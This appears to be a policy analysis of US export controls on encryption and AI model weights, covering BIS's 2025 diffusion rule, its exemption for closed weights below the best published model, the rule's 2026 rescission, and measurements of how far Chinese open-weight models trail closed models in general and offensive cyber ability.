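Encryption products scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government had controlled many of them as munitions. When President Clinton moved these products to the Commerce Department's control in 1996, they would have come under the foreign availability provisions of the 1979 Act. *Executive Order 13026*, which he signed on 15 November, kept those provisions from applying.

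Clinton gave two reasons for the order. In a letter to Congress, he wrote that he had determined that encryption exports could harm national security and foreign policy interests "even where comparable products are or appear to be available from foreign sources". The White House also stated that public disclosure or judicial review of questions about the foreign availability of encryption would reveal or implicate classified information.

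Under the order, section 4(c), the general bar on controlling freely available goods, therefore did not apply, nor did the provisions on foreign policy controls in section 6(h) or any similar provisions in the Act or its regulations. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign availability when deciding on a licence or on decontrol, but did not have to act on it.

The first reason is not absurd, although it contradicts the central premise of the foreign availability rule, that a control achieves nothing once buyers have an alternative. In a memorandum of the same day, the White House (1996) warned that international criminal organisations could use encryption to threaten Americans at home and abroad. Careful criminals could have bought foreign products, but many people use whatever comes with their computer. If popular American software had included strong encryption everywhere,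 it would have protected people who would never have looked for a foreign product, and intelligence agencies could have read fewer of the communications they collected. The argument is much weaker for hostile governments, which would have looked for foreign products.

The secrecy argument makes sense for encryption in particular. To decide whether a foreign product is comparable, officials have to judge how hard it is to break, and a public answer could tell its users whether American intelligence can read their messages. But secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the government's judgement, and officials could have made the same argument about almost any foreign encryption product.

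Opponents of the controls collected public evidence instead. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published a survey that counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them using strong algorithms. The survey didn't establish how many people used the products or how well each one worked, but the number of countries made it hard to believe that negotiations could end the supply. Under the ordinary procedure the survey could have supported a claim for decontrol, but under the order opponents could use it only to persuade.

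The government loosened the encryption controls anyway. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export licensing* (1998) eased the policy on exporting certain encryption products of any key length to banks and financial institutions in specified countries. In January 2000, Commerce let companies export encryption products of any key length to most non-government customers after a technical review. It also let people post publicly available encryption source code online without prior review if they notified the government. In January 2001, however, BIS regulations still barred foreign availability claims for encryption items that had once been on the munitions list.

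### What the two cases imply for model weights

The computer thresholds are the closer precedent for BIS's 2025 exemption of closed weights less capable than the best published model. A limit that rises with the market spares exporters from pointless licences and lets officials concentrate on products they can still withhold. But it tracks how common a product is, not how dangerous it is. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that critics of the computer decontrols made this complaint, because the thresholds were raised repeatedly without a clear account of the effect on national security. A market-based limit on weights would have the same flaw. If someone published a model that could reliably break into well-defended networks, the limit would exempt every less capable closed model, and the government would still need another way to deal with the danger.

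A moving limit also needs a good unit of measurement. MTOPS measured a single machine, so it became much less useful once buyers could link cheap computers together. BIS's proxy for a model's capability, the number of operations used to train it, has a similar weakness because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same computation. Comparing models directly avoids this problem. It also avoids the mistake over Itanium, because officials can download a published model and test it before they move the limit.

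The encryption case shows how easily a government can decide that foreign availability does not matter. Clinton needed an executive order because the 1979 Act gave exporters a rule to rely on, but the 2018 Act contains little that a President would need to set aside. Clinton's claim that an export can add harm despite a foreign equivalent applies better to model weights than his claim that secrecy prevented discussion of the evidence. Anyone can test a published model, and British and American officials have already released results comparing Kimi K3's cyber skills with those of closed models.

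Like encryption software, model weights can be copied and spread at almost no cost. But encryption software ran on an ordinary computer, while a model the size of Kimi K3 needs many advanced chips, which makes using it more like using a supercomputer. Under the National Academies' test, the published file has most of the characteristics of a commodity, but the hardware that runs it is expensive, bulky and made by few suppliers.

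A government that has lost control of the weights may therefore still be able to limit their use through controls on chips. These controls work best against a buyer who wants to run many copies at once, such as a state planning a large hacking campaign. They are less effective against a small group, which can rent time on someone else's machines or pay a foreign company that hosts the model.

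## The diffusion rule's exemption for weights below the best published model

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted closed models that fell behind the best published one. The limit could therefore rise with the market, as the old computer thresholds had. BIS never enforced the rule and removed most of it from the regulations in November 2026. Its details still matter because anyone who drafts a new control on weights will face the same choices.

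### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, a threshold that China's draft controls on its own frontier weights also use. BIS defined parameters as any values the model learns in training. The count of operations included fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but not collecting and sorting the training data.

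BIS explained how to count the operations used to train a model. In a simple model with N parameters, processing one item of training data takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4N more, so training on D items takes about 6ND operations. In a language model, an item is a token, which is a word or part of a word. By this formula, a language model with one trillion parameters, all used on every token, would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

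If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

This made it harder to get around the threshold by distillation, but it could also cover weak models. Suppose a company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then used 10^24 operations to train a small model mostly on the closed model's unpublished output. On a literal reading, the small model's total would be more than 2 × 10^26 operations, and it would need a licence even if anyone could download a better model.

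The licence requirement applied to every destination. BIS set a presumption of denial for applications involving customers headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It said it was this strict because a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and because copies of a stolen file would be hard to contain.

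A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partners hold the weights in most other countries if they stored them under specified security conditions. It did not cover Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could therefore keep its model in a data centre in Brazil to serve customers there, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to receive the same weights.

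BIS also warned cloud companies about training models for others. If a customer's parent company was headquartered outside the listed countries, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the finished weights.

### How BIS compared models

In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that it would not require a licence for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". This sounds like a direct comparison of performance, and people usually describe the exemption that way. The legal text, in Note 2 to the entry, used a different test:

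1. Identify the most advanced published model.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. "Equally capable" refers to the combined score on a set of widely used benchmarks.
3. Count the operations used to train the closed model. If the number is lower than the estimate, the closed model needs no licence under the entry.

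Performance therefore determined where the limit was set, but whether a closed model fell under it depended only on the number of operations used to train it, not on its own benchmark scores.

Measuring models by training operations lets a company work out in advance whether it will need a licence, because, as BIS observed, developers fix a budget of operations before they start training. With a performance test, the company would have to finish the model first. BIS called training operations a reasonable proxy for performance and said that it would consider better measures as they became available.

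Note 2 also provided that the estimate "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If researchers later found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, a company that had relied on the exemption would not lose it. It is less clear what would happen if a new model became the most advanced one published and had taken fewer operations to train than the last. BIS said it aimed to give exporters certainty, which suggests the limit would stay the same.

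A company could classify its own model as exempt only on the basis of guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, not on its own test results. If there was no such guidance or opinion, it had to ask BIS to classify the model. BIS did not list the benchmarks or explain how to combine them, so much would have depended on which ones officials chose and how they combined them.

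### A worked example

Let R be the number of operations needed to match the best published model. The entry covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold T was whichever number was higher:

T = max(10^26, R)

Suppose that the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train and that its developer used the most efficient published methods. Then R is 4 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is exempt, but one trained with 5 × 10^26 needs a licence.

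The result changes if the published model's own training was not the best guide to R. The table compares four cases, all with the same two closed models.

| Best published model | R | Threshold | Closed model at 3 × 10^26 | Closed model at 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took 4 × 10^26 operations, using the most efficient published methods | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | Exempt | Licence needed |
| Took 4 × 10^26, but a method already published could match it with 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
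| Took 4 × 10^26 using secret methods, and published methods would need 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Took 5 × 10^25, using methods its developer also published | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The last case is the most serious problem for the exemption. Suppose the published model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations outperforms every closed model. Anyone can download it, so controlling the two weaker closed models achieves very little. But R is below 10^26, where the entry begins, so the threshold doesn't move and both models still need a licence. The exemption doesn't cover them, even though BIS's reason for it, that nobody would bother to divert a weaker model, applies fully. A developer that is short of chips has a strong incentive to train models that perform well with less compute.

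The test could also err in the other direction, by exempting a closed model that is clearly stronger than the best published one. In the first case, the closed model at 3 × 10^26 operations is exempt however well it performs. BIS believed that closed developers had unpublished methods that let them get more capability from the same number of operations.

A combined benchmark score causes a separate problem for cyber capability. British and American testers found with Kimi K3 that a published model can be far behind the best closed models at writing working exploits. If such a model scored well on general benchmarks and had taken many operations to train, it would still raise the threshold. BIS would then exempt closed models that were much better at the task it was worried about.

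Comparing the closed model's performance directly would have solved the problem of the very efficient published model and brought the exemption closer to how BIS described it. Developers would have been less certain in advance whether a model was exempt, though BIS could have reduced that uncertainty by exempting a model that passed either test. That would still have exempted strong closed models trained with few operations, so BIS would have had to decide which mistake mattered more.

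### Closed models built on published ones

Many companies start from a published model and train it further. BIS did not want a small amount of extra training to make the resulting model subject to export controls, so Note 1 to the entry exempted these models if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher.

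Other figures for this limit come from elsewhere in the same document. BIS gave the first number as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation, but only the control list entry has legal force. The 10 per cent figure belongs to the separate provision on data generated by other models.

The reference to Note 2 is ambiguous. It most naturally means R, the number of operations needed to match the best published model. That reading also explains the fixed figure, because 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26. But the entry also has a separate set of technical notes, the second of which defines "operations". If the reference is to that note, the 25 per cent would refer to the training of the model in question. The two readings give much the same answer for a company that starts from the best published model.

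If R was below 10^26, the fixed figure applied. A company could take a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25 of its own without needing a licence, even though the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the entry's threshold. It would need a licence if it added 3 × 10^25 instead. If R rose to 4 × 10^26, the company could add up to 10^26 operations, which was the entry's original threshold for a whole model.

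Like the exemption in Note 2, this one could apply to a closed model that was better than anything published. A company with good private data might improve a published model considerably with fairly little training. BIS accepted that risk so that people could adapt open models for useful purposes.

### Little or nothing to exempt in January 2025

The exemption for models below the best published one probably had no effect when BIS issued the rule. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A published model below that level could raise the threshold only if its developer had used secret methods so efficient that matching the model with published methods would have taken more than 10^26 operations. BIS thought the developers of closed models had the important secret methods.

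The control itself may also have covered few existing models. BIS described models trained with 10^26 operations as "the next generation" and wrote that the rule as a whole would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. BIS had set the fixed threshold with foreign supply in mind, so at first the threshold itself accounted for foreign availability.

With the exemption, BIS therefore committed to stop controlling American developers' weights once a published model had overtaken their models. But because of how BIS wrote the test, the exemption applied only if the published model had also taken a lot of compute to train.

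### The 2024 NTIA report and marginal risk

BIS based its treatment of published weights partly on NTIA's July 2024 report. NTIA assessed marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. By this standard, the government should consider restricting a model when the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit, and a dangerous capability alone isn't enough.

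NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act once a risk crossed its threshold. It wanted a separate set of indicators and possible responses for each risk. It also warned that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

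NTIA wanted officials to measure, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions on open models work best before one of them has the capability, because removing it afterwards may be impossible. Officials could use closed models to preview what open models would later be able to do. If the runway was short, they would have to prepare their response before they knew much about the risk.

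BIS's exemption applied similar reasoning to closed models. If a stronger model is already public, exporting a weaker one should add little risk. But BIS measured that added risk much more crudely than NTIA had recommended. NTIA wanted the government to look at each risk separately, whereas BIS combined general benchmarks into one score, then converted it into a count of training operations.

NTIA had also warned that numerical measures go out of date, noting that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks. NTIA thought the number of training operations could help officials pick out models for closer examination, and advised them to look also at training data, methods and the results of tests on particular tasks. BIS relied much more heavily on this rough measure, using it to decide whether a company needed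 a licence.

NTIA did not work out how the government would restrict open weights if it needed to. It suggested that officials might be able to use existing powers "such as the Export Administration Act", although Congress had repealed almost all of that Act six years earlier. It also noted that any restriction would need constitutional analysis and that its effect would depend heavily on whether other countries agreed to similar limits.

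### Publication by anyone, including American companies

The exemption depended on the best model published by anyone, wherever the developer was based. If an American company published a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to match, its American competitors could export closed models trained with 3 × 10^26, even if no foreign company had anything comparable. Part 768 requires a foreign source, so those competitors could not have used an American model to support a claim of foreign availability.

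The exemption was also simpler to apply than Part 768. Nobody had to show that the supply was large enough, and the rule had no provision for the President to keep the control while negotiating with the supplier's government. Neither step would have much point for a file that is already public. For the same reason, it makes sense that the limit would not come down again, whereas BIS can reverse a decision under Part 768.

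In another respect, the exemption was narrower than foreign availability. A closed model that a foreign company sold to any buyer could count as foreign availability, but it would not have changed R because its weights were unpublished. BIS considered foreign closed models when it set the starting threshold of 10^26, but it provided no automatic increase as those models improved.

It was also unclear, as it is under section 734.7, whether weights posted under a licence that limits redistribution counted as published. If they did not, they would not have raised the exemption's threshold, and their developer might have needed an export licence to post them.

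### The gap left by open release

An obvious criticism of the rule is that a company that failed to get a licence for one foreign customer could post the weights online for everyone instead. If the posted model was the best published one and expensive to match, its release would also have exempted weaker closed models from control.

BIS's main answer was that the strongest models were closed and carefully guarded by their developers. It described weights as potentially the most valuable part of a model, so a company that earned money by selling access would be giving away its main asset to escape a licence requirement. This is convincing for most closed developers, but less so for a company that makes its money elsewhere and might publish a strong model to weaken its competitors, or for one supported by a government that wants its models used widely.

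BIS also cited the benefits of open release, including for small companies with expertise that the large developers lack. It said that small companies had used open models to make many of the best translation products, for example. NTIA added that restrictions would make it harder for researchers and officials to gather the evidence needed to judge the risks.

A control on publication by American companies would not have stopped others from publishing. Its benefit therefore depended on how far American open models were ahead of foreign ones, which BIS did not estimate in the rule.

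These answers were reasonable in January 2025, but they depended on open models staying behind. If an open model had caught up, the government would have had to decide whether to restrict the next one before its release. BIS said only that the government would keep monitoring the risks and consider what to do if they increased. It did not adopt anything like NTIA's thresholds, so no particular finding would have required officials to reconsider.

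### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft rule from White House review, and the 2025 text stayed in the regulations.

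Senator Elizabeth Warren had by then asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued on 12 May, concluded that it was. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that Commerce had suspended the rule's requirements for everyone, which changed companies' rights and obligations in practice.

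GAO also found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it. A developer that exported controlled weights without a licence could therefore have broken a regulation that Commerce had publicly said it would not enforce.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and stated that it had never enforced the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removed ECCN 4E091 from the control list but kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips. The entry had been in the regulations for 22 months, and its exemptions ended with it. A claim under Part 768 would now need a new entry to challenge.

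The November rule concentrates on computing power instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 units each, the level BIS used in 2025 to define one class of advanced chip. The aim is to make it harder for these companies to train and run advanced models on rented chips.

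With the entry removed, exports of closed weights are still subject to the general restrictions on particular buyers and uses. The Commerce Department can also still require a single company to obtain a licence, as it had already done with Anthropic in June 2026.

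## DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi: how close the published models come

By December 2026, anyone could download a model that scored as high on a broad index of general ability as any closed model on public sale before September. Published models were further behind in offensive cyber skills, where American and British testers had found a wide gap that summer. BIS has removed the control entry that a developer might have challenged, but the tests in Part 768 of the export regulations (availability in fact, a non-US source, sufficient quantity and comparable quality) are still a good way to judge which closed models the published ones can replace.

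### The main releases

In January 2025, the month BIS issued the diffusion rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main releases that followed, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family in April 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 that July and Kimi K3 a year later. The Beijing company Z.ai published GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between February and August 2026.

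Most of the larger models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model has many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. File size depends on the total number of parameters, but training compute depends on the number used per token, so N in the formula 6ND for training operations is the smaller number.

DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. The table applies the formula to these figures.

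| Weights published | Model | Parameters (used per token) | Licence | Estimated training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, largest version | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | MIT with an added condition | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
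| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Kimi K3 License | 2.2 × 10^25, if trained on 36 trillion tokens | 22% |

The parameter counts for K3 come from *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description page for the model. The token count is assumed to match Qwen3's, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than four times what Alibaba used for Qwen3.

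The estimates leave out post-training, the training that follows the initial run on text. It added comparatively little to R1 but matters more for the newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". To pass 10^26 on the same assumption, Moonshot would have had to use about three and a half times as much compute for post-training as for the initial run. It began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and posted the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

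These companies made steady progress between the headline releases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which also has a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek released V4-Pro.

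Alibaba has been less consistent about publishing weights. It launched Qwen3.6-Max-Preview as a closed model on the day Moonshot released K2.6 (Machine Herald, 2026). In July it previewed Qwen 3.8, which Tunguz (2026) puts at 2.4 trillion parameters. A closed Qwen model can still count as foreign availability if Alibaba sells access to the relevant buyers.

Newer licences also carry more conditions. Under the K3 licence, quoted in Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. This condition restricts one commercial use but not redistribution of the weights, so K3 probably still counts as published under American export rules. The condition would do little to stop a hostile government. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations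 that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly banned it.

### General capability

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek R1.

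The lag grows again until someone publishes a better model. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its score of 337 matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on about 1 September. The newest leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

K3.1 Pro came even closer on a different Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

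Other methods give a longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, estimates a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it was released in June, had roughly the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025.

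CAISI combines tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and a model rated 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance, or odds of ten to one. CAISI can use this method to compare models that were not all given the same tests, though the result still depends on the choice of tests.

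The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated three months and 7 points. Its 2024 estimates ranged from 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

The gap clearly shrank between 2024 and 2025, but it has not closed steadily since. The hosting company Doubleword fitted a straight line to the lag on one index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) treats the result as a joke and warns against relying on a single benchmark. The best published model was three months behind on that date, by Raschka's measure.

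All these figures measure the lag behind models that companies have released. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A control on closed weights can also cover unreleased models, so the published estimates may understate the lead it protects.

### Offensive cyber capability

In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, open-weight models lag further behind closed models on cyber than they do in general. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's last general estimate put the lag at four months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

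General indices barely reflect how far open-weight models can trail the best closed models on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a July test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for each stage of an exploit, from triggering a crash to taking control. The best closed models often achieved arbitrary code execution, but K3 never did. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.

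The testers also gave the models a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which they estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this is poor evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-defended network.

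Earlier measurements in 2026 had shown a shorter lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares average success on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

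CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which made its cyber lag two months shorter than its general lag. A separate study, described by 4o4 AI, put the earlier GLM-5 behind by 5.7 months. It compared models by the length of task they could complete with a 50% success rate. Task length was the time a person would need, which the researchers estimated with help from ten offensive-security professionals.

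Open models are therefore not always further behind on cyber than on everything else, since GLM-5.2 was not by CAISI's measure. But GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

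Estimates of this kind can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up, so the average covers the levels that open models have already reached. For Mythos Preview, the joint test in July showed only that the lag was longer than three months.

K3 is strikingly weak at exploits for a model with such strong general scores. The Decoder suggests distillation from American models as a possible cause, though the test results alone cannot confirm that.

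Two reports from October suggest that open models have since improved a great deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The result concerns flaws that someone else had already found, but ExploitBench also gives the model a fix to work from, so the Firefox result is a sign of real progress on a similar task.

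The other report concerns K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said that it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not raise the level of freely available hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
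|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts had a modest effect compared with the improvement since K3. Someone with the weights might also recover some of the lost ability by training the model further. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed models, but its test does not establish by how much. DeepSeek's model scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's restraint did not keep that level of skill from the public.

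### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag depend heavily on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it at 3.4 months, using a general index from Artificial Analysis. The government testers' estimates range from four months to nearly seven.

| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis general index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
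| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Combined cyber ability (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined general ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

One reason is the type of task, since a model can be good at separate steps yet fail to complete a long operation. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It treated the network results as weaker evidence because they came from fewer tests.

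Benchmarks also differ in whether their questions are public. A company can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models eight to ten months behind on the private ones but only four to six months behind on the public ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, whereas Raschka's shortest lag is for K3.1 Pro.

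CAISI's results for software engineering show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78. The tasks differ, so exposure to the public test may not fully explain the wider gap on PortBench. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its private benchmark. A finding of comparable quality should therefore not rest on a developer's public scores.

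A model can also score well without being useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. By Raschka's measure, the lag fell by only about a month between R1 and K3. If Cloutier and colleagues are right, the practical change was much greater, because by then both open and closed models had become good enough for paid work.

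How much computing testers allow per task also matters. AISI limited every model to 100 million tokens on the simulated networks. A run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved cost 28 cents each with V4-Pro and $12.50 each with Opus 4.5.

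Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, so they don't help one that stalls at the same step every time. If K3's true success rate on the simulated network is one in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. That rate is uncertain, though, because it is based on a single success in ten attempts, and failed attempts against a real company might alert its defenders. On AISI's short tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens did not change which closed models the open ones matched.

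Finally, CAISI and AISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for a control on weights, because a thief or foreign buyer with the weights can remove the safeguards. The scores may overstate how useful a closed model would be to an attacker who only uses the public service.

### Enough copies, but not always enough chips

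For published weights, the quantity test depends mainly on hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200s, advanced AI chips with 141 gigabytes each. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve that number. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

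Buyers can rent that capacity instead. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven companies offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Buyers can run smaller models on their own hardware for less money, but the quality is lower. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best closed models from a year or less earlier.

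The need for chips limits how many people can use K3, but it is a weak reason to say that K3 fails the quantity test. A buyer who obtained the weights of a closed American model of similar size would need much the same hardware. The need for chips would count against K3 only if the American model needed far fewer of them, or if the buyer already had enough for the American model but not for K3.

### How much of the supply is Chinese

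The best published models have not always been Chinese. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model from July 2024, was 71 days behind the closed leaders at release, closer than R1 was six months later. But by August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter covers only requests sent through it, so these figures are a rough guide to worldwide use.

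American and French companies still publish large models. Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's report that month, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and it immediately became the leading American open-weight model on Raschka's index. Its score of 323 matched the level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, which put Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier at release.

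Without Chinese models, the best open-weight model a buyer could have downloaded on 3 December would have been an American one about six months behind the best closed models in general ability, instead of about three. Chinese models probably make a larger difference in offensive cyber skills, because the open-weight models that led the 2026 cyber evaluations, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all came from Beijing companies.

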